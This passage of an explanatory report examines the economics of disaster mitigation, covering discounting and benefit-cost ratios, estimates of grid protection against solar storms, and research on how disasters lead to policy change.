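*A* covers only the damage the remedy would prevent, which may be much less than all the damage the disaster would do.

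In an invented example, strengthening a dam costs $20 million, lasts 50 years and would prevent a failure that does $1 billion of damage. Engineers estimate a 0.1% chance of failure each year, so the work saves an average of $1 million a year.

| | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of $1 a year for 50 years | $25.73 | $13.80 |
| Value today of the losses avoided | $25.7 million | $13.8 million |
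| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Break-even annual probability | 0.078% (1 in 1,290) | 0.145% (1 in 690) |

The work is worth doing at a discount rate of 3% but not at 7%. A high rate weakens the case for remedies that last a long time, because a dollar of damage avoided in the fiftieth year is worth about 23 cents today at 3% and about 3 cents at 7%. The rarity of the disaster doesn't add to this effect, since the dam is as likely to fail next year as in the fiftieth.

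On April 8, 2025, the White House budget office raised the discount rate for federal mitigation projects from 3.1% back to 7%, the rate set in 1992. FEMA requires a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1, and the new rate applied to any project it had not yet awarded, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* (2025). A project with a 50-year life now needs a ratio of about 1.8 at the old rate to reach 1 at the new rate.

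The break-even probability is most useful when the true probability is poorly known. If experts disagree about whether the dam's risk is one in 300 or one in 900, its owner doesn't have to decide who is right, because at a discount rate of 3% the work saves more than it costs under either estimate.

### The Institute's estimates

The best-known American figures come from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019). The Institute, which Congress chartered, estimated the costs and benefits of protection against floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and wildfires. Its fact sheets, *Mitigation Saves* (2020), give these totals:

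| Kind of mitigation | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting 2018 building codes instead of 1990-era design | $1 billion a year | $13 billion a year | 11:1 |
| Building beyond the codes | $4 billion a year | $16 billion a year | 4:1 |
| Retrofitting private buildings | $520 billion | $2.2 trillion | 4:1 |
| Protecting utilities and transport | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4:1 |
| Federal grants, 1993–2016 | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6:1 |

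The annual figures cover one year's new buildings and count the losses those buildings would avoid over 75 years. Modern codes save so much relative to their cost partly because they add 1% or less to the cost of construction.

These ratios use a discount rate of 2.2%, the Institute's estimate of the real cost of borrowing. At 7%, the ratio falls from 11 to 5 for adopting codes, from 4 to 2 for building beyond them, and from 6 to 4 for federal grants, so all three still save more than they cost.

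The ratio for grants would fall further if the Institute discounted future lives as it discounts future money. It values preventing one death at $9.5 million in 2016 dollars, following the US Department of Transportation, and gives smaller values to injuries and post-traumatic stress. It doesn't discount any of these, arguing that at any positive discount rate, a cup of coffee today would outweigh a million lives far enough in the future.

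The argument has some force, but discounting dollars and not lives also leads to the odd conclusion that a government could always do better by investing its safety budget and saving more people later. The money would earn interest, and a life saved later would count as much as one saved now.

Whether to discount lives and injuries like money matters because avoided deaths, injuries and trauma make up $68 billion, or 43%, of the benefits from federal grants. They make up 89% of the benefits from wind projects, many of which are tornado shelters, so the benefit-cost ratio for those projects stays at about 5 even at a 7% discount rate. By a rough calculation, discounting lives and injuries like money would cut the overall ratio for grants from about 6 to 4.5 at a 2.2% discount rate, and from about 4 to less than 2 at 7%.

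The Institute expects the grants to prevent about 600 deaths, which it values at $5.7 billion, a small part of the $68 billion. Nearly all the rest comes from preventing about a million non-fatal injuries, so the result depends heavily on how well its models predict injuries.

Some of the study's sponsors had an interest in the results. The federal housing department funded the 2019 edition. According to the Institute, the funders of earlier editions included FEMA, which awards many of the grants, and the International Code Council, which writes the codes with the 11:1 ratio. The Institute says its sponsors only supplied information. It also published its formulas and results at other discount rates, so outsiders can check how much each assumption matters.

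### Newer estimates

The lowest recent figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office, a part of Congress with no stake in selling mitigation. Its *Federal Spending for Flood Adaptations* (2024) found that each dollar spent on flood protection prevents an average of $2 to $3 of damage. The Institute's ratio for federal flood grants is 7. The Institute looked mainly at buying and demolishing flood-prone houses, while the budget office also included dams, levees and beaches. But the Institute's ratio drops to 3 at a discount rate of 7%, so the difference may be due as much to method as to the kinds of project.

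The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2024 Climate Resiliency Report* gives a much higher figure, a saving of $13 for every $1 spent on mitigation. The Chamber, a business lobby, produced the report with its foundation and the insurer Allstate. Of the $13, $6 is avoided damage, which is an assumption built into the model. The other $7 is the median reduction in wider economic costs across 25 hypothetical disasters, which the Chamber's announcement describes as causing between $1 billion and $130 billion in damage and clean-up costs.

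The $7 is a conditional benefit-cost ratio, meaning one calculated as if the disaster were certain to happen. For the invented dam, the conditional ratio is 50, because $20 million of work prevents a $1 billion loss if the dam would otherwise fail. The ordinary ratio is only 1.3, because the dam probably won't fail. Some estimates for protecting power grids from solar storms are conditional too. The Chamber's $6 matches the Institute's figure for federal grants, which accounts for the chance that no disaster happens. If the $6 came from that figure, the $13 adds an ordinary ratio to a conditional one, and the two aren't comparable.

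Success stories can also overstate the return to expect from mitigation. Anheuser-Busch spent $11 million strengthening a Los Angeles brewery shortly before the Northridge earthquake of 1994, and according to the Institute's fact sheets, the work saved $2 billion. The company did act early, but it could not have expected a return of about 180 to 1 when it paid for the work.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beyond the Payoff* (2025), from the same sponsors, reported that each dollar not invested could cost "up to $33" in lost economic activity. The campaign's *Climate Resiliency Report Social Media Toolkit* gives the average as $22.60. Lost activity is a different quantity from avoided damage, so neither number should be compared with the Institute's ratios or with the $15 that Healy and Malhotra estimated from county records.

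### Why averages mislead

People often quote an average ratio as though it applied to any project. In the 2018 edition of *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves*, the Institute complained that others had used its earlier figure of $4 saved per $1 spent, which covered only FEMA grants, to justify every kind of mitigation.

Projects that win federal grants are not typical of everything a town might build. RAND, a research organisation, explains that the law requires FEMA to fund only cost-effective mitigation, so projects whose benefits fall short of their costs should never reach the sample. The Institute recalculated the benefits for a sample of grants instead of relying on applicants' figures, but it could not study the projects that FEMA turned away. For building beyond the codes, the Institute counted only places where the extra work would save more than it cost.

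Those places can be a small part of the country. Making new buildings stronger against earthquakes than the code requires saves more than it costs in about 400 of roughly 3,100 counties. A special fire code for new buildings would benefit only 21% of the nearly 48,000 census blocks that the Institute examined for wildfire. Savings from federal mitigation grants also vary by state, from nearly $7 per dollar spent in Kansas to just over $3 in California, according to Stauffer's *USA: Data highlight state-by-state benefits of federal natural disaster mitigation grants*.

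Savings depend as much on the measure as on the place. In earthquake-prone areas, strapping a water heater to the wall saves $24 per dollar spent, mostly by preventing fires, while strapping down a television saves $2. In a flood plain, buying and removing houses saves more than $6 per dollar, while raising existing houses saves $2.

The evidence is thinnest for infrastructure, such as bridges, power plants and water systems. The Institute hoped to study grants from the federal Economic Development Administration. It reviewed 859, but only 16 protected utilities or transport from natural hazards, and only 12 of those had enough data, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk. The 4:1 ratio comes from those cases and some projects on the West Coast. It shows that such work can save more than it costs, but it is a weak basis for predicting the savings from another bridge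 or substation.

Even for a single house, the next dollar spent on mitigation usually saves less than the average dollar. American codes require new houses on the coast to stand one foot above the level of a 100-year flood. In Alabama's most exposed coastal areas, adding one more foot saves about $31 for each dollar it costs. Adding nine feet instead saves about $12 per dollar on average. If every foot costs the same, the last eight feet save only about $9 per dollar on average, and the highest of them save less.

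A legislature deciding whether to add $1 billion to a grant programme needs to know what the additional projects would return. The average return on past projects is probably higher, but perhaps not by much. BRIC could fund only a fraction of its applications, so some good projects probably went without money.

### Affording a good ratio

The Institute's retrofits would save four times what they cost, but the $520 billion would have to be spent long before most of the savings arrived. Federal grants over the 23 years in the study averaged about $1.2 billion a year. At that rate, paying for the retrofits would take more than 400 years.

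A homeowner faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Protecting an existing house from wildfire could cost $72,000, on the Institute's cautious assumption, and prevent losses worth $130,000. Those benefits average about $3,500 a year when spread over 75 years at the Institute's discount rate. A 30-year loan for the work at 7% interest would cost about $5,800 a year, which is more than the work saves, and some of the savings would go to neighbours and later owners. Strapping the water heater takes $20 and two hours' work, so almost anyone can afford it.

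A high ratio of savings to cost doesn't always mean a large gain. Spending $100 to save $2,400 has a ratio of 24 and a net gain of $2,300, while spending $1 million to save $4 million has a ratio of only 4 but a net gain of $3 million. If money is short, it makes sense to start with the highest ratios, since they prevent the most damage per dollar. A town with a small budget may therefore be right to leave a worthwhile levee unbuilt, provided it has spent the money on something better. An owner who can pay for everything gains by making improvements until the next one would save less than it costs.

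### When waiting makes sense

If nothing is expected to change, a remedy with a ratio above 1 is worth doing now, because waiting only postpones the gain. Waiting can be better if the remedy is getting cheaper. Call the value today of the avoided losses *B*, and suppose the cost *C* will fall by a fraction *d* over the next year. Building now gains *B* − *C*. Building next year gains *B* − *C*(1 − *d*), which is worth less today by a factor of 1 + *r*. Comparing the two shows that it pays to wait a year when

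benefit-cost ratio < 1 + *d* ÷ *r*

This calculation includes the risk that the disaster happens while the owner waits. The dam has a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.3 at a discount rate of 3%, so a fall in cost of 1% a year would justify a delay. Modern building codes, which have a ratio of 11 at a discount rate of 2.2%, would have to get cheaper by about 22% a year to justify one. High-return remedies are therefore seldom worth postponing in the hope of a lower price.

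Waiting for better knowledge can also be worthwhile. Suppose engineers think the dam's annual chance of failure is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.02%, and they could find out which with a year's study. At a 3% discount rate, strengthening the dam now gains $8.3 million on average but has a 50% chance of wasting most of the $20 million. Waiting for the study and building only if the risk is high gains $15.3 million on average, minus the cost of the study.

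If the work cost $4 million instead of $20 million, it would save more than it cost at either probability. The study could not then change the decision, and waiting for it would lose about $700,000 in expected benefits.

A cheap partial remedy, such as watertight doors at Fukushima, can protect a site while its owner investigates a more expensive one. But an owner learns little about a rare disaster by waiting unless somebody studies the risk in the meantime, and Maryland's bridge authority did not study it.

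Delay also means missing some opportunities. A builder can raise a new house by a foot cheaply, and the Institute's ratio for that is 6:1, compared with 2:1 for raising an existing house. If a town spends ten years considering a new code, builders will keep building houses to the old one during that time.

The case for waiting is weakest when the first clear evidence is likely to be the disaster itself or irreversible damage. According to the Richmond Fed's *Dealing with Disasters*, the economist Martin Weitzman thought that people might not agree on how to handle the most uncertain catastrophes until the danger was more apparent, by which time the remedy might not work. His example was climate change, where cutting emissions does little to lower temperatures once they have risen.

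## Is it worth hardening power grids against solar storms?

A severe solar storm can black out a power grid. Remedies range from a few weeks of engineers' time to billions of dollars of equipment. Most published estimates of their savings assume that a storm will happen. After accounting for the odds of a storm, the cheapest remedies still look like excellent value, but it is doubtful that the most expensive are worth buying.

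### From the Sun to a transformer

The storms that threaten power grids begin with a coronal mass ejection, in which the Sun throws out billions of tonnes of charged particles, along with a magnetic field. If the cloud is heading for Earth, it usually arrives one to four days later and disturbs the planet's magnetic field. These changes create an electric field in the ground, much as a moving magnet creates a current in a coil of wire. The electric field is strongest where the rock conducts electricity poorly.

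Long power lines give the resulting current an easy path. It can rise from the ground through a transformer at one end, run along the line, and return to the ground through a transformer at the other. A field of 5 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line adds up to 1,000 volts.

Normal grid current alternates 50 or 60 times a second, magnetising a transformer's iron core first one way and then the other. The current from a solar storm changes so slowly that it acts like a steady push in one direction, and for part of each cycle the core cannot be magnetised any further. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), the transformer then distorts the grid's current, which can make automatic safety switches disconnect healthy equipment, and puts an extra load on the grid that can make the voltage collapse. Stray magnetism also heats the transformer's metal parts and may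 ruin its insulation or melt its windings.

On March 13, 1989, a solar storm brought down Quebec's entire grid in 92 seconds. Distorted currents caused safety switches to disconnect equipment that supported the voltage. Five lines from hydroelectric stations in the north then disconnected, and about six million customers lost power. The provincial utility, Hydro-Québec, reconnected half of them in about seven hours and most in nine. *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (Oughton, 2021) puts the utility's own costs at C$13.2 million, though customers' losses were probably much larger.

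The same storm overheated a transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. A replacement was available, but the plant was still shut for six weeks, and electricity from elsewhere cost about $400,000 a day.

Quebec's is the only large blackout that GAO attributes to a solar storm. Of the 22 extreme storms between 1933 and 2017, GAO found only two that damaged transformers or caused large outages anywhere in the world, along with two less severe storms that did so. The storms of 1859 and 1921 were probably larger, but they struck before modern grids existed. Some researchers expect storms of that size about once a century, and the modern record gives little idea of what they would do.

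### What grid operators can do

US forecasters can warn of a possible storm up to three days ahead. They learn much more when the storm passes a satellite about a million miles from Earth, usually about 40 minutes before it arrives. In October 2003, they had only 14 minutes. Grid operators can do a lot in that time if they already have a plan.

One option is a switching plan, which lists the lines and transformers operators should disconnect so that less current reaches the vulnerable ones while customers keep their power. New Zealand's grid owner, Transpower, used such a plan in the storm of May 2024, when current through the ground connections peaked at 113 amperes. A model in *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (Oughton, Renton and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the peak would have been at least 200 amperes without the plan. The same model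 predicted 103 amperes with the plan, close to the actual peak.

Operators can also split the grid into "islands" that run separately. In New Zealand, this would mean connecting a large hydroelectric station directly to the aluminium smelter that uses much of its power.

Blocking devices, which are capacitors placed between a transformer and the ground, are a more expensive remedy. They let alternating current through but stop the steady current from a storm. A device protects its own transformer, but the current it stops can flow to other transformers instead, so engineers have to study the whole network before installing a device.

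An American grid operator began testing a blocker on a high-voltage line in 2015. The device worked 14 times during a two-day storm that June and 33 times in all by August 2018. But none of those storms was strong enough to threaten the grid, and no power line failed during one, so the blocker's own safety system went untested. The operator told federal regulators that the technology was promising but not ready for wide use. The industry had no manufacturing standards for blockers, and the models engineers used to plan the grid did not include them.

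Routine upgrades also help, because the old mechanical safety switches that contributed to the collapse of Quebec's grid are more easily triggered by mistake than the digital ones utilities can now buy.

### Why the loss estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the damage from a great storm run from a few billion dollars to trillions.

| Estimate | People without power | Length of outage | Loss |
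|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 1990 (US northeast) | Most of the region | Up to 2 days | $3–6 billion |
| Metatech, 2008 (US) | 130 million | Years | $1–2 trillion in the first year |
| Lloyd's of London, 2013 (North America) | 20–40 million | 16 days to 2 years | $0.6–2.6 trillion |
| Oughton and colleagues, 2017 (US) | 8–66% of the population | Not estimated | $6.2–41.5 billion a day |
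| Oughton and colleagues, 2026 (US, 250-year storm) | About 5 million | Not estimated | $1.81 billion a day |

The main disagreement is about how many transformers a storm would destroy. The largest ones are custom-built, and in 2014 the US Department of Energy found that a replacement took 5 to 16 months to arrive. If a storm destroyed hundreds at once, parts of the country could be without power for a year or more. But if the grid's voltage collapsed before the transformers were damaged, as in Quebec, most would survive, and operators could probably restore power within days.

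The trillion-dollar figures depend on a storm destroying many large transformers. John Kappenman of Metatech, an engineering company, proposed a worst case in which more than 300 were lost. The US government asked JASON, a group of independent scientific advisers, to check it. JASON reported in 2011 that it could not examine the data or the code because they were proprietary, and that the estimate extrapolated from small samples. It also noted that transformers in Quebec and Finland had carried high currents without catastrophic damage. JASON agreed that the grid was vulnerable but did not find the worst case convincing.

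A study commissioned by Lloyd's, an insurance market, reached a similar total. According to Oughton, the study used assumptions about transformers' age and design to estimate which ones would overheat and how long customers would go without power. It then multiplied the electricity they would lose by its value to them, which it put at $2 a unit for households, $8.40 for industry and $19.38 for other businesses. The lowest estimate is for an outage of just over two weeks for some customers, and the highest is for one lasting up to two years.

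The 2026 estimate models the physical effects of a storm on the grid, using a method described in an earlier version of the study, *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used records of past storms to estimate the electric field in the ground, calculated the current through each substation, and gave each one a probability of failing. They assigned people and businesses to the nearest substation and added the losses that would spread to suppliers. The published version estimates that a 100-year storm would cost $1.22 billion a day and a 250-year storm $1.81 billion a day, according to the science magazine Eos. At the higher rate, an outage would have to last 11 months to reach the bottom of the Lloyd's range.

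Oughton and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they count only overheating transformers. They leave out voltage collapse and cascading failures, in which one part of the grid brings down the next, so their total would not include an event like Quebec's. But the model also raises the estimate by exposing every place to its own worst field at the same moment, which no real storm would do, and by ignoring backup generators. When the researchers compared the model with currents that a utility in Tennessee measured in May 2024, the correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.70, depending on the site. The true cost could therefore be higher or lower than $1.81 billion a day.

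### New Zealand's ratios with the odds included

The New Zealand study compares remedies in the most detail. Transpower supplied data, staff time and some salary support, and one of its engineers is a co-author.

Oughton and colleagues first consider an extreme storm that nobody has prepared for. Any substation that would carry more than 500 amperes goes out of service. Much of the South Island has no power for three days while the storm passes, and reconnecting everyone takes up to three more. The North Island depends partly on electricity from the south, so it has to cut its use by 20% for six days. Few transformers burn out, because operators or safety equipment disconnect them first.

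The researchers estimated the economic loss in four ways. Two start with households that stop spending and two with businesses that stop producing, and all four trace the effects on other industries. With no preparation, the country loses between NZ$0.74 billion and NZ$1.48 billion, depending on the method. The table uses the method that gives the highest losses, which makes mitigation look best. Each row includes the measures in the rows above it, and the last column was calculated for this report.

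| Measures in place | Cost (NZ$) | Loss in the storm (NZ$) | Ratio if the storm happens | Ratio at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.48 billion | – | – |
| Switching plan | 250,000 | 1.47 billion | 55 | 8.4 |
| Islanding | 500,000 | 1.32 billion | 330 | 51 |
| Limited blockers (12) | 24.75 million | 0.63 billion | 34.4 | 5.3 |
| Extensive blockers (34) | 68.75 million | 0.48 billion | 14.6 | 2.2 |

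The study's own ratios are conditional, so they treat the storm as certain. To allow for a 1% annual probability over a 30-year life, at a 5% discount rate, multiply them by

0.01 × (1 − 1.05^−30) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 0.154

All four packages still save more than they cost. If the storm comes only once in 250 years on average, the benefit-cost ratio falls to 0.9 for extensive blockers but is still about 2.1 for limited blockers.

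These ratios compare each package with doing nothing, so the cheap measures make the expensive ones look better. A grid owner that already has a switching plan and islanding needs to know what the blockers would add. In millions of New Zealand dollars, the first 12 return

(1,320 − 630) ÷ 24.25 × 0.154 ≈ 4.4

and the next 22 return

(630 − 480) ÷ 44 × 0.154 ≈ 0.5

Using the study's highest loss estimates, the first 12 blockers are a good investment, but the other 22 recover only about half their cost. Using the lowest estimates, the first 12 return roughly twice their cost and the other 22 about 0.3 times theirs. The first 12 would break even if the storm had an annual probability of 0.23%, or about one in 435 years. The other 22 would need a probability of about 1.9%, or one in 53 years.

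Much of the blockers' apparent benefit comes from a plausible assumption about repair times. The researchers assume that the disruption would last six days without blockers, four with limited blockers and three with extensive ones, because crews would have fewer vulnerable sites to deal with. If losses are proportional to time, the shorter disruption accounts for nearly two-thirds of what the first 12 blockers save and all of what the other 22 save.

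The estimated cost of islanding may also be too low. The NZ$500,000 covers only engineers' time, but the plan assumes an agreement to "block two transformers" at the smelter's substation. If that means buying two blockers at the study's price of NZ$2 million each, the conditional ratio drops from 330 to about 37, and the ratio at 1% a year from 51 to less than 6.

However, the study leaves out some large losses. If the smelter lost power for more than about four hours, the molten aluminium would solidify and wreck the production line. Replacing the line would cost about NZ$500 million, and lost production would cost another NZ$165–440 million after subtracting the expenses the smelter would save. These losses greatly strengthen the case for islanding, which is meant to keep the smelter running. They add much less to the case for the blockers if islanding has already kept the smelter running.

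The totals also exclude deaths and damage to other equipment. The last 22 blockers would break even if they prevented about NZ$136 million of such losses in the storm. That is possible, since steel mills are also sensitive to power cuts, but the study does not estimate these losses.

### When islanding makes things worse

*A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) shows why operators need to test an islanding plan on the whole network. It examines a harsher kind of islanding than New Zealand's, in which operators would black out a few substations for six hours to keep the transformers there from burning out.

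The researchers wrote three algorithms for choosing which substations to cut off, then tested each choice in 12 simulated storms. Three of the simulations used data from real storms, and nine used storms with return periods of 50 to 250 years.

| Island | Substations | Cost each time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | $109,000 | Raised losses in 10 of the 12 storms |
| B | 2 | $113,000 | Saved money in the nine return-period storms, raised losses in all three real ones |
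| C | 1 | $204,000 | Saved more than it cost in all 12 |

Island A failed because cutting off one part of the grid pushed current into other parts, which the procedure for choosing the island ignored. The procedure for choosing Island B accounted for these shifts but not for the direction of the electric field in a real storm. Island B left the state about $400 million worse off in the May 2024 simulation.

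Island C returned between 50 and 17,300 times its cost. Verma and colleagues chose it using the same three real storms they later tested it on, which gave it an advantage. They also assumed that a burnt-out transformer would take 365 days to replace, and counted the full daily loss for all of them. If other equipment could restore power in a week, the benefit would be about 2% as large. Island C would then roughly break even in the storm where it did worst and still do very well in the others.

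These ratios are conditional too, but multiplying them by 0.154 would be wrong, because a blocker costs the same whether or not a storm comes, while operators pay for this kind of islanding only when they use it. The number of false alarms matters more. If operators blacked out the substation ten times for every storm that would have destroyed transformers, each useful blackout would cost ten times as much.

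In a regional version of the national model, the May 2024 storm put 323,000 Virginians at risk of losing power, at a cost of $137.8 million a day. The actual storm caused no blackout on that scale. The regional model probably overstates how easily transformers fail, and if so, the national estimate of $1.81 billion a day may also be too high.

### The dispute over the American standard

American grid companies already have to prepare for solar storms. In 2013 the federal regulator, FERC, told the standards body, NERC, to address the danger. By April 2015 operators had to have written procedures for a storm, such as bringing spare generators online or taking vulnerable equipment out of service. A second standard, TPL-007, came in 2016. It requires owners of large transformers to assess whether their systems could withstand a 100-year storm and to correct any critical weakness, but does not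 require them to buy blockers.

In March 2026 two groups that campaign for stronger grid protection, the Center for Security Policy and the Secure the Grid Coalition, filed a *Complaint and Petition* (2026) asking FERC to demand much more. They argue that TPL-007 is weak because the industry votes on its own standards, and that the standard's 100-year storm leaves out the great storm of 1921, which produced a field of 20 volts per kilometre. They also say that switching procedures cannot keep the current out of a grid that is still running, and that nobody has tested whether circuit breakers would work with so much steady current through them.

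The campaigners' figure of 20 volts per kilometre is plausible, since the field in a 100-year storm reaches about 25 in the worst-affected place in the earlier version of the US study. But they want utilities to assess their equipment against 85 volts per kilometre, more than two and a half times the study's peak for a 250-year solar storm. That figure comes from an international standard for the pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth. A country may have good reasons to prepare for a nuclear attack, but solar storms alone do not justify assessing equipment against that level.

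The complaint puts the cost of protecting the whole US grid at about $4 billion, a figure from another campaign group, the Foundation for Resilient Societies. It says this protection would also prevent $10 billion a year in damage from everyday solar activity. If both numbers were right, the equipment would pay for itself in less than five months.

The $10 billion figure is hard to believe. It rests partly on a study that found insurance claims for electrical equipment were about 20% more common on the most magnetically active days. GAO reports that federal researchers consider the evidence for this link inconclusive. Solar storms are generally stronger nearer the poles, but the claims showed no such pattern.

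Without the $10 billion, the case for blockers depends on how long the power would be off. The US study's 100-year storm causes losses of $1.22 billion for each day of the outage. If $4 billion of blockers would prevent all of those losses, then at a 1% annual probability, over 30 years and at a 5% discount rate, the blockers would be worth about $188 million today for each day the outage would last. They would break even if it lasted about 21 days. NERC and Los Alamos National Laboratory expect a blackout without much equipment damage to last three days or less, but replacing a large transformer takes much longer than 21 days.

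A brief blackout could also justify the spending if it covered enough of the country. In the most extreme scenario from 2017, two-thirds of Americans lose power, at a cost of $41.5 billion a day. If blockers could prevent three days of that, they would be worth $4 billion even if the annual probability of such a blackout were only about 0.2%. Oughton considers a blackout of that size highly improbable, and nobody has shown that blockers would reliably prevent one.

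Commercial interests complicate the argument. The company that developed the blocker used in the American trial would profit if blockers were required, and it was one of GAO's sources on how the device had performed. The campaigners say they take no money from firms that would benefit from their proposals. Utilities have an interest in avoiding rules that could leave them with costs they can't recover. To address this, the complaint includes a request that FERC let utilities charge customers for the work.

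NERC asked FERC to reject the complaint, saying its current standards were sufficient, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Pushes Back on GIC Complaint* (2026). FERC rejected it. One commissioner agreed with the decision but wrote separately that work on the danger should continue as knowledge improves.

### Which remedies does cost explain?

Cost is a fairly good reason for no country to rush to put a blocker on every large transformer. The last 22 devices in New Zealand return about half of what they cost, and the American programme is worthwhile only if blackouts would be very long or very widespread. Finding the money is a smaller obstacle, since $4 billion is about $12 per American.

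Cost is a less convincing explanation for the absence of blockers at the most exposed sites. New Zealand's first 12 blockers would return about 4.4 times their cost on the highest loss estimates and about twice their cost on the lowest. Doubts about the technology are a better reason to hesitate, because a blocker that fails or diverts current could damage the grid it is meant to protect. A utility could reduce those doubts by installing a few blockers and measuring how the current changes elsewhere in the grid.

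Cost does not explain why operating plans were adopted so slowly. New Zealand's switching plan took seven engineers about four weeks. Transpower had it ready before any storm had blacked out the country, although a transformer there had failed during a storm in 2001. American regulators required written procedures, the cheap remedy, before considering the expensive one, but the requirement took effect only in 2015, 26 years after Quebec's grid collapsed.

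## What does a disaster change, and for how long?

A disaster does not always change policy, even when its causes are clear. After the 2011 freeze, Texas legislators asked only for a review. The 1980 bridge collapse led to a calculation, which owners of older bridges could ignore. Other disasters have changed the law within months.

### Why attention is not enough

John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", argued that governments adopt a new policy when three things come together. As DeLeo and colleagues summarise his account, officials must be paying attention to a problem, somebody must have a remedy ready, and the politics must be favourable. The politics include which party holds power, what organised groups want and how officials read the public mood. Kingdon called problems, remedies and politics "streams", and each can develop for years without the others. For example, engineers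 may design a sea wall years before any mayor wants to build it.

When the streams meet, a "window" opens in which advocates can get their remedy adopted. Worsening statistics sometimes make officials notice a problem, but often the problem needs what Kingdon called "a little push", such as a disaster. The disaster only draws attention to the problem. If the port town's council stays interested in floods for a year after a surge, but engineers need two years to design and price a wall, the window will close before the council has anything to vote on.

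Thomas Birkland, in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), relates the attention a disaster receives to how much news coverage it gets, how much death and damage it causes, how widely the harm spreads, how many groups mobilise to discuss it, and whether the people speaking approve of existing policy. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that his model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes.

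### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland examined, among other things, what witnesses talked about when they testified to Congress. After a particular earthquake, they talked mostly about relief, but when no particular earthquake was under discussion, they talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. Witnesses on hurricanes talked mostly about relief in both situations.

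Birkland also matched California's earthquake laws to the disasters that preceded them. These are some of them:

| Earthquake | What followed in California |
|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Stronger school buildings (1933) |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Zoning around active faults (1972) and safety rules for hospitals (1973) |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Safety rules for buildings that house essential services (1986) |
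| Loma Prieta, 1989 | Bonds to strengthen public buildings (1990) |
| Northridge, 1994 | A programme to strengthen or replace old hospitals (1994) |

California has damaging earthquakes so often that almost any law would follow one within a few years, which makes the list weaker evidence than it looks. But some links are hard to dismiss. For example, the Long Beach earthquake wrecked schools, and the law that followed was about schools. The Mexico City earthquake also suggests that a place can learn from a disaster somewhere else.

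Birkland attributes the difference between the two hazards mainly to how well organised the earthquake experts were. Scientists founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, while local business promoters were playing down the danger. Structural engineers formed their own institute and borrowed from research on nuclear blasts. By the 1970s these groups had allies in Washington, including Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, and in 1977 Congress created the national earthquake programme. It did not create a windstorm programme until 2004, when it copied the earthquake one.

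Experts matter a great deal because few members of the public campaign for mitigation, a situation disaster researchers call "policy without publics". If nobody outside the profession is demanding stronger buildings, engineers have to keep raising the subject between earthquakes and have a draft proposal ready when the next one comes.

Birkland lists other differences between earthquakes and hurricanes. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, so people can't count on leaving in time. California had several large earthquakes, while the worst hurricanes were fewer and more scattered. Strengthening a building is an engineering job, but protecting a coast from hurricanes often means telling people not to build there, which is unpopular. With only two hazards to compare, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the experts.

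Birkland thought Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, was the only hurricane that had influenced state policy as much as the big earthquakes did. It exposed shoddy construction and lax inspection. Florida changed its building code and its enforcement, created a fund to cover catastrophic insurance losses, and from 1999 set aside $10 million a year for mitigation. The state did this without a professional community as strong as California's, so enough damage in one place can sometimes make up for a lack of organised experts.

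### Oil spills and nuclear accidents

The Exxon Valdez spill and the Three Mile Island accident show how visible damage and existing divisions affect what happens after a disaster. According to the publisher's summary of *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997), outrage over the damage from the Exxon Valdez ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spills. The years of argument had also left legislators with many proposals to choose from.

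In 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The harm was hard to see, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already far apart, so each side could treat the accident as proof that it had been right. The political results were less concrete, although the nuclear regulator and the industry did tighten training and emergency planning, which they could do without waiting for Congress to agree.

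### Why many disasters change little

Some disasters attract plenty of attention but lead to no new law. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, where each side responds by promoting its own account of the problem, so more attention leads to more argument. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that a single disaster seldom creates an opportunity for policy change by itself, and that change comes more often after several similar disasters.

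Blaming one person or firm can also make wider change seem unnecessary. Birkland collected the explanations that circulated after three corporate crises. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, they included an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. The hamburger chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers for an outbreak of food poisoning, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor for a fatal crash. If a drunk captain caused the spill, sacking him seems enough, and nobody has to ask why one man's mistake could cause such a large spill. The oil industry still faced new rules, though, probably because so many groups had mobilised.

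Victims can get the blame too. After Hurricane Katrina, some people attributed the disaster to poor residents' decisions to live below sea level. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, Birkland gives this as an example of people shifting blame away from the powerful.

The same essay sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns:

| What officials do | Birkland's example |
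|---|---|
| Change policy at once, with little or no investigation | The USA Patriot Act, after September 11 |
| Publish an incomplete report that states the obvious or protects officials | The White House report on Hurricane Katrina |
| Change policy in ways unrelated to the investigation | The Department of Homeland Security, created two days before the September 11 commission |
| Investigate carefully, then change nothing | Some aviation safety inquiries |
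| Investigate carefully, then act on the findings | NASA, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia |

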